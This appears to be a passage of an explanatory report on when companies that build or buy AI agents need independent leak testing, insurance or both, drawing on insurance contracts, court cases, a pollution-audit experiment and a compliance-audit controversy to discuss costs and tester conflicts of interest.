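A vendor can also insure a promise about how well its product works. The vendor and the insurer agree on a target, such as 92% accuracy on a defined set of data, and an independent party tests the product. The vendor then guarantees that level of performance to its customers, and the insurer covers what the vendor owes if the product falls short. Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018. Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) describes similar cover, which Armilla issues only after it has evaluated the AI system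 and the system has passed.

Armilla provides a warranty on the accuracy of Private AI's software, which removes personal details from text. The bank could use such software to strip names from records before its agent reads them. Suppose the vendor guaranteed that the software would catch 99% of names, and it caught exactly that share. About 2,000 of the bank's 200,000 customers would still have their names exposed, and the warranty would pay nothing because the product had met its target. If the software caught only 97%, the bank might be able to claim even if nobody outside the bank saw the records. A warranty therefore suits a buyer who worries that a product won't work as advertised, but it is a poor substitute for a policy that pays for the harm a leak causes.

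### Travelers v. International Control Services

A policyholder can lose its cover because of what it told the insurer before the policy began. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Its chief executive signed a statement that the company protected administrative access with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers issued a policy that began on 4 April and, according to Reed Smith (2022), was worth $1 million.

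In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used the extra login check only for its firewall, not for the server. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, arguing that it would not have issued the policy had it known this (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022).

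The case ended within two months. The two companies agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, with no cover "to any person or entity" for past, present or future claims, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Because they settled, no judge decided whether the statement was false or whether any false part mattered enough to justify cancellation. The case shows what an insurer can achieve by threatening to cancel, but it sets little precedent.

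A similar dispute could arise if the bank's AI vendor told its insurer that an independent tester checks the agent before every release, when the tester had checked only one version, a year earlier. If the insurer cancelled the policy, the bank could lose the protection it relied on, even though the bank had said nothing false. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*, the lawyers Bortnick and Meer advise companies to have evidence ready for every safeguard they claim in an application. For an AI vendor, that evidence would include dated test reports that name the version tested.

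A policyholder who makes an honest misstatement may still be paid part of a claim. The Coalition contract follows a British law, the Insurance Act 2015. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If it would have refused to sell the policy, it can cancel the policy and return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion. For example, if the vendor paid $10,000 for a policy for which the insurer would have charged $25,000, the insurer would pay 40% of a claim.

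A test result can also count against a policyholder that ignores it. Coalition excludes losses from any event or error that a senior executive knew about before a set date, usually the start of the first policy, and could have expected to lead to a claim. If a tester had told the bank's risk manager about the flaw and nobody repaired it, the insurer could cite that report as a reason not to pay. Skipping tests to avoid this exclusion would be risky, because it also applies to what an executive "could have reasonably foreseen". It is safer to repair the flaws a tester finds and tell the insurer about any that remain.

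### Losses that money can't restore

A bank can replace a leaked account number within days, but it can't replace a customer's home address or erase a record of payments to a clinic, and anyone who copied the data may keep it indefinitely. In 2020 an extortionist who had stolen therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, published some of them and demanded money from individual patients. Vastaamo went bankrupt the following year. The main benefit that a cyber policy provides to affected people who don't sue is two years of credit monitoring, which would do nothing about the kind of harm those patients suffered.

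A trade secret can lose its legal protection as well as its secrecy. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A company that gives its source code to an AI system without a confidentiality agreement could have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures. Access limits, a contract that forbids training on the code and a recent leak test would all help, but they wouldn't make the code secret again if the system published it. A court can order a competitor that stole a secret to stop using it, but the order is little help once everybody knows the secret.

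Insurers rarely pay for what such a secret was worth. Coalition covers the cost of restoring lost or damaged files but excludes "the economic or market value of any digital assets, including trade secrets". After a leak, the owner usually still has its files, so there may be nothing to restore. Insurers presumably exclude this value partly because it is hard to establish, since it depends on how long the secret would have lasted and what competitors would have done without it.

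The leaked product plan is a different problem because it belonged to the bank's customer. Coalition's definition of a data breach includes another company's information if the policyholder received it under a signed confidentiality agreement or has a legal duty to protect it. But the contract also excludes claims over the misuse of a trade secret, so whether it pays might depend on how the customer's lawyers describe the loss. Armilla's explicit cover for trade secret disclosure would help here. National Law Review's *Affirmative Artificial Intelligence Insurance Coverages Emerge* (2025) reports that Google Cloud's programme can also cover trade secret losses linked to malfunctioning AI tools. A company that wants to insure its own secrets should ask whether such cover pays for its own loss or only for claims by others.

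Insurers cover damage to reputation, but only narrowly. Coalition pays for profit lost because of news about a leak, starting 14 days after the first report and continuing for 180 days. The policyholder must prove that the news was the sole and direct cause of the loss. An account closure in the first week, or a customer's decision a year later not to take out a mortgage with the bank, falls outside that period.

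## Deciding who needs a test, a policy, both or neither

Neither a test nor a policy is cheap. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz guessed that AIUC charges five figures for a small product and six for a large one, and Kvist said the range was broadly right. A company that uses a dozen AI tools therefore has to decide which ones justify the expense. Whether a tool needs a test and whether it needs a policy depend on different facts, so the company can decide on each separately.

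### A sorting rule

A buyer has more need of an outside test when the data is more sensitive and when it can't check the system itself. A buyer with its own security team can plant canaries and hide instructions in emails without hiring anyone. A buyer without one has to rely on an outside test or the vendor's word. Even a skilled buyer can't check for cross-customer leaks unless the vendor provides a second account. According to Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, buyers have no reliable, independent way to know whether an AI system will perform as promised, and vendors of good systems can't prove that theirs are better. Resaro sells independent checks, but any buyer who sees only a sales demonstration does have this problem.

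The need for an insurance policy rises with the size of the possible loss relative to the money of whoever would bear it. A loss of $8 million would close a small company but barely affect a very large one. The need is also greater when outsiders could be harmed, because people whose records leak can collect compensation only if whoever owes it can pay.

A vendor's wealth matters only when deciding whether it needs an insurance policy. A rich vendor's agent can leak data as easily as a poor one's, but the rich vendor can pay for the damage.

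A company can also reduce its need for both a test and a policy by changing what the system does. In *Insurance for AI*, Loeber doubts that AI mistakes will create a major new class of insurance, and expects businesses to avoid the uses with the worst possible outcomes and keep people in the loop where appropriate. The bank, for example, could limit its agent to questions about opening hours and mortgage rates. It would then have little reason to pay for a leak test or a policy, but it would lose most of the agent's benefit.

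### Four cases

The table applies the rule to four companies that sell AI products.

| Company | Leak test | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company that handles customers' trade secrets | Yes | Little need of its own, though its customers may need some |
| Start-up that handles health records | Yes | Yes, if an insurer will sell it |
| Start-up whose agent makes costly commitments but sees little private data | A short one; a test of the commitments matters more | Yes |
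| Tool that writes advertising copy | Usually no | Usually no |

Suppose the cloud company sells a coding assistant that reads its customers' unreleased software. Kvist told Fortune that GitHub Copilot's customers were wary of it because of intellectual property risks. This could mean leaks of the customers' own code or copyright claims over the code Copilot wrote, and only a leak test would help with the first. Insurance would add little for the cloud company, which could pay most claims out of its own funds. Its customers are in a weaker position, since the contract may cap what they can recover and insurers rarely pay for the value of a lost secret, so they should care much more about the test results than about the company's ability to pay.

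The health start-up might turn recordings of appointments into doctors' notes. It has $3 million in the bank and holds records on 50,000 patients, who didn't choose the software and might not know that their clinic uses it. It needs both a test and a policy, but it may struggle to buy the policy. Dattani thinks some systems that handle health data may be uninsurable. If no insurer will cover the start-up, the clinic could rely on its own cyber policy, start with a few hundred patients, or insist that the start-up delete each recording as soon as the doctor approves the notes. An insurer's refusal is also a reason for the clinic to examine the product more closely, although the insurer may only lack data on losses.

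The third company's agent orders supplies for restaurants. It sees prices and quantities, which are of little use to a thief, but it can commit money to orders, so it can cause losses without leaking any data. A single mistake may cost very little. Air Canada lost C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a customer, according to CSIS. But an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If this one could commit $20,000 per order and placed 300 wrong orders overnight, the bill would reach $6 million. AI systems for valuing houses lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust when prices changed, according to the podcast Data Science Conversations.

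This start-up needs someone to test whether the agent exceeds its authority or misreads prices. It also needs an insurance policy that explicitly covers such mistakes, because one written for data leaks would probably not pay for them. A rule that a person must approve any order above $5,000 might prevent more losses than either the test or the policy.

### Whether a copywriting tool can go without both

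The fourth case resembles Labenz's advertising company, which Dattani suggested might not need insurance. Under the sorting rule, a tool that works only from public information doesn't need a leak test either, although Dattani wanted an outside test for almost every valuable use of AI. The advertisements will soon be on television, so a thief gains little by seeing them early, and a five-figure certificate could easily cost more than any leak.

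The answer depends on what customers put into the tool, which can change even if the product doesn't. The tool holds personal data if a retailer uploads its customer list to personalise advertisements, and a trade secret if a carmaker uploads photographs of an unannounced model. Either customer would have good reason to ask for a test. The vendor could also refuse such material in its terms and block it where possible, which may be cheaper.

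Advertising copy can also cause losses without a leak, because it can defame a competitor or copy someone else's work. CSIS lists a $110 million defamation claim against Google over AI-written search summaries. A plumber's general liability policy would normally cover some claims over advertisements, but the insurer could remove that cover at the next renewal by adding Verisk's optional exclusion for generative AI. The plumber example therefore works well for data leaks but less well for insurance in general.

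Dattani cited ordinary business software as a precedent, since vendors often sell it without insurance. But CSIS says business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant insurance. Both may be accurate for different sales. A shop that pays $30 a month for scheduling software probably won't ask about insurance, while a bank that hands over its customer records probably will.

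The precedent is weaker for agents than for ordinary software, because their sellers promise more. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that a general chatbot comes with no specific promise, but the maker of a customer-support agent may claim that it will resolve a certain share of enquiries and can deal directly with the public. Kvist concluded that "thicker" promises need thicker insurance.

### How the needs differ by role

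A **vendor** often wants a test or a policy because it helps sell the product. Data Science Conversations reports that Munich Re has one product for companies that use AI internally and another for AI vendors that need to win the trust of large customers. According to Labenz, Andrew Lee, whose company makes an agent called Tasklet, said the agent had a very good record so far but still wanted a policy, if only to show to prospective business customers. This is only an anecdote, and Tasklet sponsored the episode, but it shows that a vendor may value a policy for more than its payouts. Small vendors also have the most to gain from the payouts. Dattani thought companies that build applications on other firms' models need insurance most, because they can't back large promises with their own money.

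A **buyer** needs test results for the setup it will use, and should read its existing policies before it shops for an AI policy. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argue that fears about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. If the bank's cyber policy explicitly covers prompt injection and has a high enough limit, a separate AI policy might duplicate it. The bank still has to consider whether its vendor could pay what it owes.

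An **in-house builder** has no vendor to compensate it for a leak. If the bank wrote its own support agent, its cyber policy and capital would have to cover the losses, so it would need at least as much insurance as a bank that buys an agent from outside. It would also be testing its own work. A large bank can assign the test to a security team that doesn't report to the developers, while a small one would probably have to hire a tester. Kvist said that companies building their own support agents pay for certification because they want confidence before deploying the agent. In-house builders can give a tester the source code, logs and databases, which an outside buyer rarely gets to see.

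A **frontier AI company**, one that develops the most advanced models, could easily pay for an ordinary leak itself. It needs testing more than anyone else, because thousands of vendors build on its models and a single flaw might expose all their customers' data. For the same reason, its largest possible losses exceed what insurers will cover. CSIS cites a report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and is paying from its own funds.

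Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure its own risks. A captive sets money aside for a bad year, but it brings in no outside money unless it buys insurance itself. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. Its policyholders would own it, so each developer's money would help pay for the others' failures. That would give them a reason to watch one another, but a loss large enough to threaten all of them could still exceed their joint funds.

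### The bank's vendor in figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the bank's vendor would owe the bank $8 million if data leaked, and the chance of a leak is 2% a year. The vendor's expected loss is 2% of $8 million, or $160,000 a year. An insurer offers to cover the whole amount for $300,000 a year. The premium is higher than the expected loss because the insurer has to pay its staff and brokers, hold capital in reserve, and allow for the possibility that the true chance is above 2%.

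A vendor with $2 billion should turn this offer down. It can expect one leak in 50 years, and over that time it would pay $15 million in premiums to avoid an $8 million bill.

A vendor with $5 million would go bankrupt after a leak. Its owners would lose that money and the business's future profits, which might be worth $15 million today, for a total loss of $20 million. Since 2% of that is $400,000 a year, the policy is worth buying at a premium of $300,000 if the insurer pays in full. If there were a one-in-four chance that an exclusion would block payment, the policy would be worth exactly $300,000, and the owners would only break even.

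The owners would decide differently if the business had no future profits to protect. They could then lose no more than the $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year, because bankruptcy would wipe out the other $3 million owed. They would have good reason to refuse the policy even though their customers need it badly. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

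This is why the bank may want to require insurance instead of leaving the choice to its vendor. Without a policy, the bank could recover at most $5 million of the $8 million, and probably less after other creditors took their share. The expected shortfall is 2% of $3 million, or $60,000 a year, so the bank could sensibly pay somewhat more for an agent from an insured vendor. An insured vendor is also more likely to stay in business and repair the agent. But the requirement would achieve little if the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees, so the bank would have to negotiate both terms together.

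Suppose a test, followed by repairs, cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5% a year. The expected loss on the $8 million falls from $160,000 to $40,000 a year, a saving of $120,000. If testing costs $80,000 a year, even the vendor with $2 billion should pay for it.

The $120,000 excludes harm that the vendor never has to pay for. A leak might cost the bank and its customers another $10 million in lost business, wasted time and distress that no contract makes the vendor repay and no policy covers. The same repairs would prevent an average of $150,000 of that harm each year, bringing the total benefit to $270,000. A more thorough test costing $200,000 would be worthwhile overall, but the vendor would lose money if it paid the whole bill.

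| Yearly figures | Before the test | After the test and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss, vendor with $2 billion | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss, owners of the vendor with $5 million and a profitable future | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium | $300,000 | $75,000, if the insurer keeps the same margin |
| Expected harm that nobody repays | $200,000 | $50,000 |

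The test also changes how much the policy is worth. After the repairs, the small vendor's owners should no longer pay $300,000 for it, because their expected loss is only $100,000. They should still buy it if the premium falls to $75,000, since one leak would close the company.

The likelihood of a leak is the least reliable part of a calculation like this. If the repairs cut the risk only to 1.5%, they would save the vendor $40,000 a year, half the cost of an $80,000 test. A tester can't measure that likelihood directly, only the number of failures per attempt, so somebody has to guess how many attackers will try in a year and how skilled they will be. The size of the loss and the vendor's funds are easier to estimate, so a buyer can usually be more confident about whether its vendor could survive a leak than about how likely the leak is.

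### Evidence of demand

Many companies say they want insurance for AI. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who make or influence their organisations' insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for risks from generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included it. Cybersecurity was the risk they most wanted to insure, named by more than half. The study was for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

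Respondents had to work for an organisation that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so they were not typical of all businesses. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it. Ten percent may also be a small sum. For a company that spends $40,000 a year on insurance, it comes to $4,000, which wouldn't buy much cover against an $8 million loss. The survey question also didn't specify how much the cover would pay or what it would exclude.

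Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms, those with up to 20 employees, would pay the extra 10%, compared with more than 70% of medium and large firms. The sorting rule suggests that the smallest firms often need insurance more, since they can least afford a large loss. Jia and colleagues suggest that small firms are less willing to pay because they are more sensitive to cost and think they are less exposed. Another possible reason, from the bank example, is that owners with little to lose gain little from insurance. This supports the case for buyers to ask small vendors for a policy, because many may not buy one unprompted.

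Companies that had suffered a severe AI failure wanted insurance more than others did, but frequent minor failures didn't necessarily increase demand. This fits the rule, because a company can absorb small losses and needs help only with large ones. It is also a concern for insurers, because the riskiest companies may be the most eager to buy.

In February 2025, more than 60% of medium and large firms surveyed believed they already had cover for generative AI. Many may have been right, because few policies mentioned AI then. Verisk's exclusions and insurers' own versions have since made that belief much less reliable, so some firms may need a policy without knowing it.

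Demand for outside testing looks weaker. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt describes demand for independent assurance, which includes both tests and audits, as currently low. Pratt works at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups. At a workshop it co-hosted in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Most people at such an event have a professional interest in assurance, so the figure doesn't measure what buyers think, but it suggests that many people who would like to sell more assurance see few customers asking for it.

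Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists five reasons that the Partnership on AI found for this:

- Many organisations don't know what can go wrong with AI.
- Some that do know have never heard of independent assurance.
- Others are waiting for regulation to settle.
- Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents.
- Developers already have testers of their own.

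None of these reasons implies that the systems are safe. The fourth reason is an obstacle to leak testing, because a company may leave its system untested for fear that the tester will leak something. Using made-up records solves part of this problem, since the tester never needs to see a real customer's data. But a thorough test still requires the vendor to trust the tester with its code and settings.

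The strongest argument against paying for an outside test is that a large developer's own team may know the system better than any outsider and may find more flaws. But if the developer publishes no flaws, a buyer can't tell whether the team found none or the developer chose not to publish them.

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand, and that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing it. Of the 76 people at the Glasgow workshop who answered a question about how to raise demand, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as incident reporting, while fewer chose promoting insurance. Pratt suggests that people may understand insurance less well or expect it to be less effective.

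Vendors disagree about whether a package of testing and insurance is worth buying. When AIUC launched in July 2025 offering a certificate and insurance, Konrad (2025) reported that start-up founders had mixed reactions. ElevenLabs and Lovable have since become customers, so at least some vendors see value in the package, but two customers are too few to show what the thousands of companies that sell agents think of it.

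### Legal duties to audit or insure

Laws in Europe and the United States often require companies to check how they protect personal data, but they do not require an outside leak test for every AI system. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may hand personal data only to suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting it. The contract must require the supplier to provide evidence of compliance and to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. If the bank had customers in the EU, it could use this audit right to ask for an examination of the agent.

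Under Article 32, both companies should also have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security. The article doesn't require an outsider to run the tests. The regulation applies only to personal data, so the cloud company's customers couldn't rely on it to protect source code.

Under rules that took effect in January 2026, California requires a yearly cybersecurity audit of businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The requirement also covers businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. The largest businesses must finish their first audit reports by April 2028, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee. The audit's listed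 subjects include penetration testing, but a business might satisfy the rules without anyone trying to trick its AI agent.

Much of the bank's customer data falls outside the California rules because a federal financial privacy law already covers it. Under that law's guidelines, banks should regularly test their key security controls and have outsiders or independent staff run or review the tests. It is unclear whether this expectation extends to the agent.

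Other state laws require outside audits of frontier AI companies, but for a different purpose. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois will require third-party audits from 2028 under a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. CSIS reports that New York requires audits too, and objects that neither state licenses the auditors or attaches legal consequences to their findings. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, sponsored the CSIS research. An audit for catastrophic risks wouldn't show the bank whether a small vendor's support agent reveals account balances.

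No general law in the United States or the EU appears to require a company to insure an AI system against data leaks. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists AI laws that American states enacted in the current session, up to August 2026, and none of their titles mentions a duty to insure. This is weak evidence, since a longer law could include such a duty in one clause. The closest rules concern physical accidents. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

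In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, then withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to CSIS, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear power plants do. He is concerned about catastrophes caused by frontier AI, but the argument for protecting outsiders also applies to data leaks, because a bank's customers can't negotiate with its vendor.

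A duty to insure would be harder to introduce than a duty to test. A vendor can nearly always find someone to test its agent, even if the results are bad, but it can't force an insurer to sell it a policy. While insurers are still adding AI exclusions, compulsory insurance could put the health start-up out of business even if its software had passed every test.

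## Choosing who selects and pays the tester

When no law requires an outside test, the bank's vendor usually decides whether to have one, picks and pays the tester, and decides who sees the report. The bank relies on the result but has no say in these choices. The vendor wants a clean report because it helps sell the agent, and it can hire someone else next year if it doesn't get one. A tester who fails many clients may therefore lose work to more lenient ones.

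A tester can favor whoever pays them without lying, by spending two days on injection attacks instead of ten, accepting a narrow scope, or rating a leak "moderate" where a stricter colleague would call it "critical". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. The public rarely sees the contracts for these assessments.

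A vendor can also get a misleading result from honest testers. Suppose each tester tries different attacks, and the agent has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the vendor hires three testers and shows the bank only the best report, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The bank would see a genuine pass and wouldn't know about any failures.

### Credit ratings before 2008

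The standard warning about this arrangement comes from finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds and mortgage securities paid rating agencies to judge how risky those investments were. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Critics blamed the payments, but the agencies might also have made an honest mistake about house prices, as many others did.

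*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that help to separate these explanations. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments that bundle many loans or bonds together. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, so the agency had better judgements available than the ones it sold. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

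Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Honest mistakes wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings. An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation by assigning the payment system at random.

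### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

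But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. For textile plants, which made up most of the sample, a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new system with four parts:

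1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose or dismiss its auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool.
3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

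Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75–100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

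The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment if reports were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

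The evidence is weaker for pollution than for reporting. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants under the old rules had extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment also can't show how much each of the four parts contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. Repeat checks alone would still let lenient auditors win clients more easily, and assignment alone would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work.

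### What carries over to tests of AI systems

The bank's vendor hires its own tester, as a plant in Gujarat hires its own pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in all markets for third-party audits, but warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Tests of AI systems differ from pollution audits in at least four ways.

Accuracy is harder to define for an AI test than for a chimney measurement, where two people using the same instruments should get similar numbers. A second tester of the bank's agent might find a leak only because they used a cleverer attack, which wouldn't prove that the first tester was careless. A repeat check works better if the second tester reruns a sample of the recorded attempts on the same version of the agent. That would expose invented results, but it wouldn't show whether the first tester had tried hard enough.

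One could measure the tester's effort by hiding a known weakness in the test copy, such as a search index that returns another customer's made-up record, and checking whether the tester reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The vendor would have to cooperate without telling the tester, so someone else would have to choose the weakness and supervise.

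AI systems also change faster than factories. In the ten days between a test and a repeat check, the vendor could replace the model or add a tool. The vendor would therefore need to keep a frozen copy of the version the first tester examined.

The third difference is that an accurate report may have weaker consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters faced a regulator that could shut them down. A vendor whose agent leaks made-up records in a test may lose some sales, but only if buyers read the report and act on it.

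Finally, an AI tester may need longer to learn the client's system than an auditor in Gujarat, who could visit a plant for about a day. The bank's tester has to understand the agent's tools, logins and data paths. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs. They also note that auditors may care more about their reputations in a market with a few large firms, but that recent American history suggests this isn't enough to keep reports reliable.

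### The Delve allegations

Dozens of software companies sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 audits, and some also refer their customers to the accounting firms that perform them. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported in February 2026 that some of the software companies promise results within weeks or even hours. Accountants said this put pressure on their firms to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that some competitors' reports were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman has a commercial reason to criticise cheaper rivals, but his complaint predates the best-known case.

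That case concerns Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of its clients, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking compliance. The main allegations were that:

- Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before anyone had independently reviewed the evidence.
- It supplied false evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place.
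- More than 99% of its clients over six months went through two audit firms, which signed whatever they received.

DeepDelver also wrote that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Development Corporate, a blog, reports the accusers' claim that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical text. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusers also alleged that some conclusions existed before the end of the period the auditor was supposed to observe.

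Delve denies the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says it issues no audit reports, and licensed auditors independently test the controls and reach their own conclusions. Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve says reports look alike because many customers adopt the same standard controls, and the board minutes are templates for customers to revise. On 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Infinity Compliance reports that Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests from April.

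Much less has been established. The Tech reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. Neither proves fraud, since an investor or client might leave just to avoid bad publicity. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a strongly critical article, mentions a class action but gives no details. No charges or court ruling against Delve appear to be public.

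Some of the concern remains even if Delve's account is correct. Delve says it gives customers a draft report to edit before the auditor issues the final one, and that it introduces some customers to auditors. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one such company has a reason to keep that company happy.

The AICPA has warned accountants about relationships of this kind. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which names no tool company, lists threats to an auditor's independence, including heavy reliance on one company for referrals, packages in which the tool company sets the audit fee, and deadlines set without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs. If safeguards can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level, the auditor should decline the work.

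### What the AICPA told peer reviewers

American accounting firms that perform SOC 2 audits have their work checked by other accountants, a process called peer review. If a firm performs SOC 2 audits, the AICPA requires reviewers to examine at least one. In May 2026 it told reviewers that one is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

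If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may select several audits, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If the reports match and the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are also identical, the firm has not tailored its work to each client, and the audits do not meet professional standards.

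This is a better check than counting identical sentences. Two companies might reasonably describe a password rule in the same words, as Delve argues, but they are unlikely to face exactly the same risks. Making the same comparison with access to the auditors' files could help settle what the similar reports in the Delve case mean.

The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews from 1 June, and it has experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions. But Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, the firm can sign reports without a completed review. Peer review also excludes consulting, so it may not cover a security company that the vendor hires to attack its agent.

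The bank can look up an accounting firm's latest peer review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), and can ask for the review itself. It can also ask the vendor to say who introduced the auditor and who set the fee.

### Other ways to select and pay a tester

The table compares five remedies, using the example of an $80,000 yearly test of an agent that 40 companies buy. The costs are invented, with a repeat check priced the same as the original test.

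| Remedy | Cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays | $80,000 for each buyer that orders its own test | The tester works for the company that relies on the result |
| Several buyers share a test | $2,000 each if all 40 join | The same, without repeating the work 40 times |
| A third body assigns the tester | $80,000 plus the cost of running the body | The vendor can't shop for a lenient tester |
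| Another tester rechecks the result | $16,000 a year on average, if one test in five gets a recheck | Testers risk exposure if they invent results |
| The tester publishes failures | Small, apart from lost sales | The vendor can't show buyers only its best result |

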